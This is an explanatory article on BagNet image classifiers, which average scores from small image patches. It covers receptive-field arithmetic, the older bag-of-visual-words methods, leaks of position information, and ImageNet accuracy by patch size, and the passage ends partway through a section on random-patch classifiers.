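# Bag-of-local-features networks and how little global structure ImageNet accuracy requires

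## What it means to classify a picture without its layout

A bag-of-local-features network is an image classifier that scores many small square regions of a picture, called *image patches*, separately and then averages the scores. Because the order of the scores doesn't affect their average, the network cannot use the positions of the patches. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes the best-known example, BagNet, which came close to the accuracy of ordinary deep networks on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark. If a classifier can score well without information about how the parts of an object fit together, a high score does not prove that a classifier uses such information.

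### The ImageNet task

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. Most research uses a smaller part of it, assembled for the image classification task of a yearly competition that began in 2010. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, had people check them by hand, and settled on 1,000 categories, or classes, none of which contains another. The 2012 edition had about 1.4 million annotated pictures. A classifier is trained on some of these pictures and then has to name the class of others.

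Every picture has exactly one correct label, because labelling every object in a million photographs would have cost too much. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and marking "apple" wrong would be unfair because a classifier cannot tell which of the two the annotators chose. The organisers therefore let each classifier give five guesses and counted the picture as correct if any of them matched the label. *Top-5 accuracy* is the share of pictures counted as correct under this rule. The stricter *top-1 accuracy* counts only the first guess. Random guessing would give 0.5% top-5 accuracy and 0.1% top-1 accuracy. Many papers report error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy.

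Top-1 and top-5 accuracy can differ widely for the same system, by 20 percentage points in a case below, so a top-5 figure can't be usefully compared with a top-1 figure. A classifier that recognizes roughly the right kind of thing, such as a small terrier, but not the exact breed is also more likely to be counted as correct under top-5 accuracy.

### From pixels to logits

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. The networks that dominated the ImageNet competition from 2012 process this grid mainly by *convolution*. A convolution places a small square of weights, often 3 by 3, over one spot of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this with the same weights across the whole grid. The result is a new grid, with high values wherever the input resembled the pattern in the weights. Each layer of a network computes many such grids,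 applies a simple non-linear function to them and passes them to the next layer, which does the same.

A unit in the first layer depends only on a 3 by 3 square of pixels. Units in later layers depend on more pixels because they combine the values of neighbouring units, which each cover a slightly different spot. The region of the picture that can affect a unit is called its *receptive field*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the smallest case, in which a unit depends on four inputs after one 2 by 2 convolution and on nine after a second.

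The general rule works backwards from the unit in question. If its receptive field measured on one layer's output is *r* positions wide, and that layer uses weights *k* wide and moves them *s* positions at a time, then the width on the layer's input is

*s* × *r* + (*k* − *s*).

Starting from a single unit, with *r* = 1, two layers with kernel width *k* = 2 and step *s* = 1 give widths of 2 and then 3. A field 3 units wide and 3 high covers the textbook's nine inputs. Larger steps make the field grow much faster. A 1 by 1 convolution that moves one position at a time leaves the width unchanged. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a study of networks for reconstructing medical images, applies the rule to one design at several depths. The receptive field was 49 pixels across in the shallowest version, 143 and 331 in deeper ones, and more than 640 in the deepest. All the pixels of the picture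 could interact only when the field was more than 640 pixels across.

Pixels outside a unit's receptive field cannot affect its response, and even pixels inside it may have little effect. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that some pixels in the field affect the response far more than others, and that the region that contributes meaningfully is usually much smaller than the full field. A unit with a small receptive field therefore cannot use distant pixels, but a unit with a large one may still make little use of them.

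ResNet-50 is an ordinary, widely used network from 2015 with 50 layers. Its final convolutional layer produces a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, for each position on a coarse grid over the picture. The network averages these lists over all positions to get one list for the whole picture, a step called global average pooling. For each class, a linear classifier then multiplies each of the 2,048 averages by a weight specific to that class and adds up the products. The sum is the class's raw score, or *logit*. The softmax formula then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities.

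Averaging and weighted addition are both linear operations, so their order makes no difference. The network could just as well apply the classifier at every position first and average the results afterwards:

logit of a class = average, over all positions, of the weighted sum of the features at that position.

An ordinary network can also be read as averaging scores from different positions at the end and discarding the positions. It is not a bag of local features, because by the final layer the features at each position can draw on information from across the picture, so the layout can affect them before the averaging. Brendel and Bethge kept the averaging and the linear classifier but reduced the receptive field to at most 33 pixels across, in a picture 224 pixels wide.

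### The bag of visual words

The idea of classifying pictures without their layout is older than deep networks and came from text classification. A program can sort documents by topic well by counting how often each word occurs and ignoring word order. In 2004, Csurka, Dance and colleagues applied the same method to photographs in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, and variants of it were the standard approach to image classification for the rest of that decade.

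Pictures have no ready-made words, so the method has to make them. It first picks many small regions in each training picture and summarises each one in a *local descriptor*. The usual choice was SIFT, which divides the region into a 4 by 4 grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. The resulting 128 numbers describe the edges inside the region but not where the region was in the picture.

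To build the vocabulary, a clustering algorithm, typically k-means, next groups similar descriptors from the training pictures, and the centre of each group becomes a *visual word*. Csurka and colleagues had about 640,000 descriptors from 1,776 pictures and found that 1,000 words gave a good balance of accuracy and speed. They warned that the analogy with words is limited, since a visual word need not correspond to anything with a name, such as an eye or a car wheel.

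To describe a new picture, the program computes its descriptors, assigns each one to the nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs. The resulting list of word frequencies represents the whole picture. O'Hara and Draper (2011) explain in *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* that this representation loses the large-scale spatial information and the relative positions, scales and orientations of the features.

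The last step is a classifier that takes the word frequencies as input. With the simplest type that Csurka and colleagues tried, their program correctly classified 73% of the bicycle pictures, choosing among seven classes. A linear classifier has one weight per word for each class, and the class score is the sum of each word's weight times its frequency. Suppose word 17 has a weight of 0.8 for "bicycle" and the picture has 1,000 descriptors. Each region assigned to word 17 then adds 0.0008 to the bicycle score, whatever the other 999 regions show. The score is therefore an average of local scores, as in the network formula above.

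Brendel and Bethge put the best ImageNet results before deep learning at up to 75% top-5 accuracy. The systems behind that figure used extensions of the plain method, above all the Fisher vector. As Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues explain in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (2013), it replaces the hard assignment to a word with a soft one and stores, in addition to a count, how the descriptors near each word deviate from that word's average and spread. In *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* (2011), Sánchez and Perronnin used such vectors to reach 74.3% top-5 and 54.3% top-1 accuracy on the 2010 edition of the task. In the 2012 competition, the runner-up, also built on Fisher vectors, had a top-5 accuracy of 73.8%, and the winner, the deep convolutional network AlexNet, had 83.6%. The list of classes changed somewhat between editions,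 so figures from different years are only roughly comparable.

The 75% figure slightly overstates what a bag can do, because these systems used some information about layout. Sánchez and Perronnin computed four vectors per picture, one for the whole and one each for the top, middle and bottom. The technique goes back to 2006, when Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce, in *Beyond Bags of Features*, divided pictures into increasingly fine grids and counted visual words separately in each cell. On a set of 15 kinds of scene, a plain bag with 200 words classified 72.2% of the pictures correctly. Doubling the vocabulary raised that to 74.8%, while keeping the 200 words and adding grids of up to 4 by 4 cells raised it to 81.1%, so on those pictures even a very rough record of position helped more than a larger vocabulary. These results left open how much of the gap between the plain bag and the grids could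 have been closed by a better local descriptor, which is the part that deep learning improved.

### Five wheels and a bicycle

Brendel and Bethge use a bicycle to illustrate the drawback of discarding layout. Suppose an image patch showing a wheel adds 2 points to the class "bicycle", a patch with part of the frame adds 1, a patch with the saddle adds half a point and a patch of empty background adds nothing. (The numbers are invented, and real patches overlap.) A photograph of a bicycle then gets 5.5 points for two wheels, a frame and a saddle, while a picture of five unconnected wheels on an empty background gets 10. If both pictures contain the same number of patches, averaging does not change the order, so the picture of wheels still scores higher for "bicycle" than the photograph does.

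BagNet, like the linear version of the older bag-of-features method, has two separate restrictions. First, it keeps no record of position, so a photograph of a bicycle cut up and reassembled with the saddle under the wheels would score about the same as the original. Second, it adds up the contributions of the local features, so a third wheel counts for as much as the first, and a wheel counts for no less when the frame is missing. A non-linear classifier on top of the feature counts would remove the second restriction, since it could learn to require two wheels *and* a frame, but it would still have no information about where they were.

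Such a model ignores *global structure*, the arrangement of parts across a picture at distances larger than the receptive field. This definition depends on a number of pixels, not on what counts as a part of an object. In a picture of a bicycle, with a receptive field of 33 pixels, the position of the spokes relative to the rim may be local and the position of one wheel relative to the other global. If the photographer steps back until the whole bicycle is 30 pixels long, it fits into one image patch, and its entire shape becomes local information. A claim that a network "ignores global structure" is therefore incomplete without a distance.

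### Texture, local shape and global shape

Local features include both texture and small shapes, although discussions of these models often treat "local" and "texture" as the same thing. *Texture* is a surface pattern, such as fur, gravel or the weave of a blanket, that repeats with some variation and stays recognisable when pieces of it are shuffled. *Local shape* is a contour or small part that fits inside one image patch, such as the curve of a beak. *Global shape* is the outline of the whole object and the arrangement of its parts, over distances that no single patch covers. Brendel and Bethge's examples of local evidence a network can pick up include a cat's fur, which is texture, and its eyes, which are shapes at that scale. A patch-limited model, meaning any classifier that pools scores from small regions, can use texture and local shape but not global shape.

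A common test uses *cue-conflict pictures*, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Whether a network answers "cat" or "elephant" shows whether shape or texture had more influence in that picture. The test does not cleanly separate local from global information, though, because a network could answer "cat" from the pointed ears alone, and each ear may fit inside a small patch.

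### Three questions to keep apart

A bag of patches does well on ImageNet, but this does not show that deep networks are bags of patches or that they cannot perceive shape. These are three separate claims, and they need different evidence.

A patch-limited model with high accuracy shows that local information is enough to reach that accuracy on ImageNet, whether or not any other network works the same way. Its score is a lower bound on the accuracy achievable from local information, as Brendel and Bethge point out when they propose BagNets as a gauge for other tasks. A patch-limited model that scores badly shows less, because a better one might exist.

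Whether a trained network relies on layout has to be tested on that particular network, say one specific ResNet-50, because the answer may differ from one network to the next. Equal accuracy can't settle the question, since two classifiers can agree on most pictures but reach their answers in different ways. An experimenter has to alter the pictures, by masking regions or moving them around, and check whether the network's logits change as those of a bag-of-features model would.

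Whether networks can use more than local features depends on what they could learn from other data or another training method. Brendel and Bethge argue that ImageNet does not require networks to learn anything beyond local features, because those are enough for the task. If they are right, heavy reliance on local features after ImageNet training reflects the task more than the limits of the network. Similarly, a network that classifies a cue-conflict picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still be able to tell a cat's outline from a dog's when there is no texture.

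## Building a network that sees only small patches

Brendel and Bethge built BagNet by removing from ResNet-50 most of the layers that combine neighbouring positions. ResNet-50 begins with a 7 by 7 convolution and a pooling step, followed by 16 blocks in groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3. Each block contains three convolutions. The first is 1 by 1 and reduces the number of features at each position, the second is 3 by 3 and combines each position with its eight neighbours, and the third is 1 by 1 and raises the number of features again. The block then adds its input to the result through a skip connection.

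A 1 by 1 convolution uses no information from neighbouring positions, so a network can stack many of them to compute complicated functions of an image patch without enlarging the patch. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) used BagNet-33 on muscle scans and describe its layout in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*. Only the first block of each group has a 3 by 3 convolution, and the other blocks have only 1 by 1 convolutions. A 1 by 1 convolution followed by a 3 by 3 convolution replaces the wide opening layer and the pooling step.

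BagNet-33 keeps 4 of the 16 block-level 3 by 3 convolutions. BagNet-17 keeps the first three of these, and BagNet-9 the first two. The last layer still gives 2,048 features per position, but each position now represents one small image patch. The linear classifier and the averaging work as before. The networks have no vocabulary of visual words. Brendel and Bethge note that an extra step could add one, but they saw no benefit for interpretability.

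In the instructions published with their code, Brendel and Bethge tell users to feed in the whole image, because the network's small receptive field already has the same effect as splitting it into patches.

### The arithmetic of 9, 17 and 33 pixels

The rule in the previous section works backwards from a unit to the picture. For designing a network it is easier to work forwards, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) provides derivations and a software library for such calculations. Let *r* be the width of the receptive field so far, and *j* the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions on the current grid. A layer with kernel width *k* and step, or *stride*, *s* changes them to

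*r*_new = *r* + (*k* − 1) × *j*

*j*_new = *j* × *s*.

The kernel spans *k* positions spaced *j* pixels apart, so the outermost two are (*k* − 1) × *j* pixels apart, and the receptive field grows by that amount. A single pixel has *r* = 1 and *j* = 1. The sequence for BagNet-33 below omits the 1 by 1 convolutions with stride 1, which change neither *r* nor *j*.

| Layer | *k* | *s* | *r* after the layer | *j* after the layer |
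|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 3 by 3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 1, first block | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Group 2, first block | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Group 3, first block | 3 | 2 | 17 | 8 |
| Group 4, first block | 3 | 1 | 33 | 8 |

With *k* = 1 in group 4, the last row adds nothing and the receptive field stays at 17 pixels. With *k* = 1 in group 3 as well, it stays at 9. The stride of 2 in group 3 remains, so all three models have patches 8 pixels apart.

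Later 3 by 3 convolutions widen the receptive field more than earlier ones, because *j* has grown by then. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists the receptive fields of VGG, an older deep network built from 3 by 3 convolutions. Its second convolution widens the field from 3 to 5 pixels, each of its last three adds 32, and the field reaches 212 pixels at the final pooling layer. ResNet-50's field is more than 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the input image. *Size Matters* (2021) points out that skip connections do not change the size of the field, because the path around a block covers no more pixels than the path through it.

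The kernel sizes alone don't determine the final stride. The stride of group 4 affects the field size only if blocks after the group's first one widen the field, and in BagNet-33 none do. A variant of the design can be used to check the stride. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), a study of finding tiny objects in large pictures, adapted BagNet to fields of 9, 33 and 177 pixels, with 3 by 3 convolutions in every block of the widest version. According to its description, every group halves the resolution, but that would make the widest field 209 pixels. The stated 177 pixels requires a stride of 1 in group 4, which leaves the patches 8 pixels apart.

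Abbaspour Onari and colleagues report a 14 by 14 grid of features from their version of BagNet-33, and the usual 7 by 7 grid from ResNet-50. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a 14 by 14 grid fits a spacing of 16 pixels, so their network probably scores fewer patches than the original, although the patches are the same size.

The next table gives the number of patches in a 224 by 224 picture, assuming no layer pads its input. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a pixel that isn't near the edge belongs to several of them.

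| Model | Share of the picture in one patch | Number of patches | Patches containing an inner pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.16% | 27 × 27 = 729 | 1 to 4 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.58% | 26 × 26 = 676 | 4 to 9 |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 24 × 24 = 576 | 16 to 25 |

### Why a patch's contribution is exact

The order of averaging and classifying makes no difference to the logit, as the previous section noted, and writing out the algebra shows what each patch contributes. Suppose the grid has *P* positions. Write **f**ₚ for the list of 2,048 features at position *p*, **w** for the 2,048 weights of one class, and *b* for a constant that the classifier adds for that class. A dot between two lists means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the network averages first, then

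logit = **w** · ( (1/*P*) Σₚ **f**ₚ ) + *b*.

Multiplication distributes over addition, so **w** can move inside the sum. The constant can move inside too, because the average of *P* copies of *b* is *b*. This gives

logit = (1/*P*) Σₚ ( **w** · **f**ₚ + *b* ) = (1/*P*) Σₚ *e*ₚ.

The number *e*ₚ is the *class evidence* of the image patch at position *p*, and the grid of these numbers for one class is the *evidence map*. Averaging the numbers across patches is called *linear pooling*, and it gives each patch the same weight regardless of what the other patches contain.

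Before BagNet, researchers had used the same algebra to map which parts of a picture contribute to an ordinary network's score for a class. Brendel and Bethge object that such maps are hard to relate to pixels, because each **f**ₚ may depend on the whole picture. In BagNet, each **f**ₚ depends only on a known patch of *q* by *q* pixels. If a patch in BagNet-33 has an evidence of 28.8 for "bicycle", it adds exactly 28.8/576 = 0.05 to the bicycle logit, and it would add the same amount in any other picture with the same number of patches.

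The exactness applies only to patches and logits. It doesn't extend to single pixels, because an inner pixel of BagNet-33's input belongs to at least 16 patches and can affect each of them in combination with different neighbours. It also doesn't extend to probabilities, because the softmax makes each probability depend on all 1,000 logits. A patch that adds 0.05 to the "bicycle" logit may therefore raise the probability of that class a lot in one picture and hardly at all in another.

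### What the small field costs in speed and size

Brendel and Bethge timed the trained networks on 224 by 224 pixel images in batches of 64. BagNets of all three sizes processed about 155 images per second, while ResNet-50 processed 570. The BagNets were slower even though a 1 by 1 convolution needs only a ninth of the multiplications of a 3 by 3 one with the same number of features. Brendel and Bethge attribute this to the BagNets' finer grids. In a typical block of the last group, replacing the middle convolution cuts the multiplications per position from about 4.5 million to 2.4 million, but BagNet-33 has 576 positions there and ResNet-50 has 49.

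*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study of defences against attacks on image classifiers, reports a BagNet only about 1.5 times slower than ResNet-50. The earlier figures imply a factor of 3.7, so the ratio evidently depends on hardware and implementation as well as design.

Replacing the convolutions also removes weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. BagNet therefore has less capacity than ResNet-50 as well as a smaller receptive field, and either could explain a lower accuracy. *Needles in Haystacks* compensated by giving the middle of each altered block 2.5 times as many features, which brings a block in the last group back to 4.3 million weights, compared with 4.5 million in the ordinary version. Brendel and Bethge kept ResNet-50's original feature counts.

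### Cropping the picture, or confining attention

A more direct way to build a patch-limited model is to cut the picture into crops, run a complete ordinary network on each one, and combine the answers. This guarantees the limit, because the network never receives pixels from outside the crop, but it requires much more computation. Because the 576 patches of BagNet-33 overlap so much, they contain 12.5 times as many pixels as the picture, and a program that treats each patch as a separate picture repeats most of its work. BagNet computes the shared parts once. According to Xiang and colleagues, one defence that takes a majority vote over a ResNet's answers on many cropped regions runs more than 200 times slower than the ordinary network. Later versions built on transformers were faster, but still more than 10 times slower than the ordinary network.

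Xiang and colleagues propose a cheaper construction from a *vision transformer*. This type of network cuts the picture into a fixed grid of squares, in their case 14 by 14 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each square by a list of numbers called a *token*. In each layer an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others. Every token can therefore depend on the whole picture after a single layer. Xiang and colleagues allow attention only within small groups of tokens. With groups of 2 by 2, no token can depend on anything outside its own square of 32 by 32 pixels, however many layers the network has. The number of token pairs to compare in each layer falls from 19,110 to 294. Rearranging the tokens into groups takes some time as well, and the overall speed ends up close to that of the ordinary transformer. (The purpose was to limit the damage an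 attacker can do, a use that comes up later.)

BagNet-33 has 576 overlapping patches, whereas the transformer has 49 separate squares, so an eye on the line between two squares never appears whole in either. Xiang and colleagues also tested groups of 14 by 1 tokens, which form strips 224 pixels long and 16 wide. For global structure, the length of a receptive field matters as much as its area, because a strip covers only 7% of the picture but runs from one edge to the other, so the network can still relate parts that are far apart along it.

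### How the limit can leak

The arithmetic above counts only kernels and strides. Other parts of a network can also let in information, and some are easy to overlook.

Padding is the most common source of information about position. Many networks surround each grid with a border of zeros before a convolution, so that the output keeps the size of the input. Units near the edge then respond partly to the zeros, which signals to later layers that the edge is close. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) measured the effect in VGG-16. The experimenters trained a small added layer to reproduce a brightness ramp from the trained network's features. The ramp was the same for every picture, whatever its content, so the layer could succeed only if the features carried information about position. The rank correlation between the layer's output and the ramp was 0.74. It fell to 0.38 when the experimenters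 removed the padding, though the network had learned its weights with padding. It was 0.01 when the added layer had only the raw picture to work with. In a separate comparison, a five-layer network trained without padding from the start reached 0.20, against 0.41 with it.

A small receptive field limits this leak but doesn't stop it. In VGG-16, the correlation rose from 0.10 for first-stage features to 0.66 for fifth-stage features, as wider fields carried the signal inwards. In a BagNet, the border can affect only the patches that reach it. The same study pasted 32-pixel-wide pictures at random places on a larger canvas and trained several networks on the result. BagNet-33 classified the pasted pictures almost as accurately as ResNet-50, with 82.7% against 83.1% on a black canvas. When the task was to label every pixel, BagNet-33 scored 30.4 for overlap with the correct areas, while ResNet-50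 scored 70.1. *Position, Padding and Predictions* attributes the gap to missing information about position. The small patches probably contribute in another way too, since a patch at the edge of the pasted picture often contains too little of it to identify the class.

Layers that compute something over the whole picture break the limit. *Needles in Haystacks* used *instance normalisation*, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread over all positions in the same picture, so every score depends slightly on every pixel, whatever the nominal field. The scores gain summary information, such as how much of a certain edge or colour the picture contains, but little information about how these are arranged. Even so, the contributions attributed to the patches are no longer exact. The *batch normalisation* in ResNet-50 avoids this problem after training, because its means and spreads are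 then stored constants.

Mixing information between positions after the local stage has a stronger effect. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines BagNet with a transformer and takes its evidence maps from the layer just before the averaging. If attention has already mixed positions by that layer, a value in the map can depend on distant pixels. The scores would still add up exactly, but they would no longer be scores of separate patches.

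Non-linear pooling changes how the local scores are combined, but not the scores themselves. *Needles in Haystacks* compared averaging with three alternatives. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest value across all positions. A smoother version takes the logarithm of Σₚ exp(*e*ₚ), in which high values dominate. Attention pooling computes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the features and add up to 1. (The study pooled features, but the formulas work the same way for scores.) None of these methods uses the positions of the patches, so the model remains patch-limited. However, each patch's contribution now depends on the other patches. Under maximum pooling, for example, a patch showing a wheel has no effect on the result if another patch has a higher score.

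In a study that compared four pooling methods, the best method for small objects depended on the task. One task was to detect a handwritten 3 among many other digits. With receptive fields of 33 pixels, all four methods did about equally well when the 3 took up a relatively large share of the picture. Maximum pooling did best when the 3 was tiny, because averaging would have diluted its signal. On microscope pictures of tissue, plain averaging and attention pooling did best for the smallest tumours, though the study had few distinct tumours to train on.

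### Checking a model with gradients

A builder can use *gradients* to test whether each entry of the evidence map depends only on its own *q* by *q* square of the input. Gradients, which training software already computes, give the rate at which one number in the network changes with each input pixel. The builder computes the gradient of one entry and looks for non-zero values outside that entry's square. Any such value means that the entry depends on pixels it should not see. Instance normalisation, for example, would produce small non-zero values across the whole picture. Small values inside the square are not a problem, because the effective receptive field is usually narrower than the theoretical one.

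During the check, batch normalisation has to use its stored constants, because statistics computed from the current batch would look like a leak. A gradient can also be zero by accident, since many units are switched off for a given picture. The builder should therefore repeat the test on many pictures, or replace everything outside the square with noise and confirm that the score stays the same.

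The gradient test cannot detect padding, because the added zeros are not input pixels and have no gradient. A picture of one uniform colour can be used instead. All its patches are identical, so every entry of the evidence map should be equal, and a rim of different values means that the border affects the result. This second test also detects the position codes that standard vision transformers add to their tokens. To check the pooling, the builder takes the gradient of the final logit with respect to the evidence map. Linear pooling gives 1/*P* at every position for every picture, while maximum pooling gives 1 at a single position and 0 at the rest.

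If a little information leaks in from outside a feature's receptive field, it hardly changes what we can infer from a BagNet's accuracy about local information, but it invalidates a proof of security. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks like BagNet to defend against *adversarial patches*, regions of a picture whose pixels an attacker may set freely. It relies on the small receptive field to prevent the attacker from affecting most local features. A layer that pools over the whole picture would let the attacker affect all of them.

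### Why shuffled tiles still change the score

Cutting a photograph into square tiles and shuffling them generally changes BagNet's answer, even though the network ignores the positions of its patches, because the tiles do not match those patches. BagNet-33's patches overlap and start every 8 pixels, so many of them cross the line between two tiles. After shuffling, such a patch contains parts of two tiles that were not neighbours before, with an artificial edge between them. According to Brendel and Bethge, this overlap is why it is hard to scramble a picture while keeping its local features the same.

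The size of the effect depends on how many patches lie wholly inside one tile, since shuffling leaves those unchanged. With tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, no 33-pixel patch fits, so shuffling can alter all 576. With 56-pixel tiles, 144 patches (25%) stay unchanged, and with 112-pixel tiles, which cut the picture into quarters, 400 (69%) do. BagNet-9 is much less sensitive, and 79% of its patches stay unchanged even with 56-pixel tiles. These counts assume that tiles move by multiples of 8 pixels, as they do when they swap places on these grids. Otherwise the unchanged regions would not line up with the positions the network samples.

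When shuffling an image's tiles lowers an ordinary network's accuracy, part of the drop comes from losing the layout and part from damage at the seams between tiles. Testing a BagNet on the same tiles gives a rough estimate of this damage, because a BagNet doesn't use layout beyond the width of a patch. Shuffling the entries of BagNet's evidence map instead of the pixels removes the layout without creating seams, and it leaves the average, and therefore the logit, unchanged.

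## Training the model and measuring accuracy by patch size

Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet the way most researchers trained ResNet-50 at the time, with no adjustments for small patches. They used the default ImageNet script from Torchvision, a widely used software library. The script shrinks each training picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels and cuts out a random square of 224 by 224 pixels. After every batch of 256 pictures, it changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A momentum of 0.9 carries most of the previous change into the next one. The learning rate, which sets the size of the changes, started at 0.01 and dropped by a factor of 10 every 30 epochs (passes through all the training pictures).

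Nothing in the training data marks which patches show the object. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Write *s* for the probability of some class, and let *y* be 1 if that class is the label and 0 if it isn't. The error then changes with the class's logit at the rate *s* − *y*. Since the logit is the average of *P* patch scores, the error changes with each single score at the rate

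(*s* − *y*) / *P*.

This rate is the same for every patch in the picture, so in a photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, training pushes equally hard on the tench evidence from the fins, the grass and the angler's fingers. The push on grass largely cancels out because grass also appears under many other labels, but the push on fingers does not. Brendel and Bethge found that fingers in front of a greenish background were among the strongest cues for tench, because people tend to photograph the fish in an angler's hands. Training therefore favours patches that separate the classes, whether or not they belong to the object.

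### Accuracy at 9, 17 and 33 pixels

The trained network reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. A single AlexNet scores about 80.5% too; the 83.6% that won the 2012 competition came from averaging several such networks. For 9-pixel patches, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists 70.0%, which is below the best systems from before deep learning.

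Later papers reported top-1 accuracy. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) give 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3% for pretrained BagNets with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. *PatchGuard* reports 56.5% for BagNet-17 and 76.1% for ResNet-50. The small difference for BagNet-17 probably comes from different weights or a different way of cropping the test images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) also report 76.1% top-1 accuracy for ResNet-50, with 92.9% top-5 accuracy.

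The last column below shows the results of a newer training recipe, which Xiang and colleagues applied to both kinds of network.

| Model | Top-5, older recipe | Top-1, older recipe | Top-1, newer recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 41.4% | – |
| BagNet-17 | 80.5% | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 87.6% | 61.3% | 73.0% |
| BagNet with 45-pixel patches | – | – | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 76.1% | 80.1% |

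Under the older recipe, BagNet-33 trails ResNet-50 by 5 points in top-5 accuracy and by 15 points in top-1. One reason the top-5 gap is smaller is that a model can confuse a few similar classes and still be scored as correct. When the correct class is among BagNet-33's top five guesses, it comes first in 70% of cases, compared with 82% for ResNet-50 and only 59% for BagNet-9. With small patches, a model can often narrow a thousand classes to a few, but it picks the correct one less often.

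The other reason is that two accuracies close to 100% cannot be far apart. Counting errors removes this effect. BagNet-33 makes 1.7 times as many top-5 errors as ResNet-50 and 1.6 times as many top-1 errors, so by this measure the gap is about the same for top-5 and top-1. For BagNet-17 the factors are 2.7 and 1.9, so the gap is wider for top-5. "Close to the accuracy of ordinary networks" is a fair description of the 2019 top-5 results in percentage points, but a less fair one of top-1 accuracy or the number of errors.

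### What newer training recipes add

Xiang and colleagues trained their BagNets and ResNet-50 from scratch with a recipe from *ResNet strikes back*, a paper on getting better results from the ResNet architecture. Such recipes generally train for longer and distort the training images more strongly. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy rose 4 points over the older result, while BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 gained about 12 points each. This narrowed the gap between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 from 15 points to 7.

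Better training closed about half of the earlier gap without changing the patch size, so small patches did not cause that half. The newer BagNet-33 comes within about 3 points of the older ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues' transformer, a quite different design that confines attention to 32-pixel squares, reached nearly the same accuracy as the newer BagNet-33, at 72.7%.

Accuracy gains shrink as patches grow. Going from 17 to 33 pixels adds 5.7 points, while going from 33 to 45 adds only 1.7, although the 45-pixel patch has almost twice the area of the 33-pixel one. ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, scores 5.4 points higher than the 45-pixel model. Some of that difference may come from BagNet's lower capacity rather than its limited patch size.

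Ordinary networks have improved too. Xiang and colleagues report 83.7% for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues report 84.1% for a version of DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features from a much larger collection of unlabelled images. The best BagNet in the table is about 9 points behind both. The transformers also differ from BagNet in architecture and training, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of patch size.

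### How much the exact scores matter

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether BagNet-33 needs the exact values in its evidence maps. In one version of the test they raised every value below a threshold to the threshold and left the higher values alone. In the other they turned the map into zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the evidence exceeded the threshold. A class's score is then simply the share of patches that pass:

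score of a class = (number of patches with evidence above the threshold) / *P*.

At certain thresholds, top-5 accuracy in this second version stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. Brendel and Bethge conclude that the strength of the evidence is not decisive. At those thresholds, BagNet-33 is very close to the older method of counting visual words, except that a deep network determines what is counted and one patch can count towards several classes.

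Experiments in *PatchGuard* on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, complicate this a little. Setting negative evidence values to zero lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Also capping positive values at 5 lowered it much more, especially for small patches. BagNet-33 fell from 97.2% to 94.1%, BagNet-17 from 95.9% to 87.9%, and BagNet-9 from 92.5% to 73.8%. *PatchGuard*'s explanation is that with a small receptive field, few patches favour the correct class, so these few need high values to outweigh the rest.

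The two results are compatible. A cap reduces strong evidence but not weak evidence, so many weak patches can outweigh a few strong ones. A well-placed threshold instead removes the weak evidence. BagNet seems to depend more on the difference between strong and weak patches than on the exact values of the strong ones. However, the experiments used different sets of classes, and Brendel and Bethge tested only the 33-pixel model.

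### Random patches and scattered pixels

BagNet still uses a 50-layer network to score each patch. Thiry and colleagues asked how accurate a classifier can be without learning any features. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and picked 2,048 patches of 6 by 6 pixels at random from the training set as a dictionary. Before comparing patches, they *whitened* them, which means they subtracted the average patch and rescaled the result so that all patterns of variation count about equally. Without whitening, the comparison would mostly reflect overall brightness.

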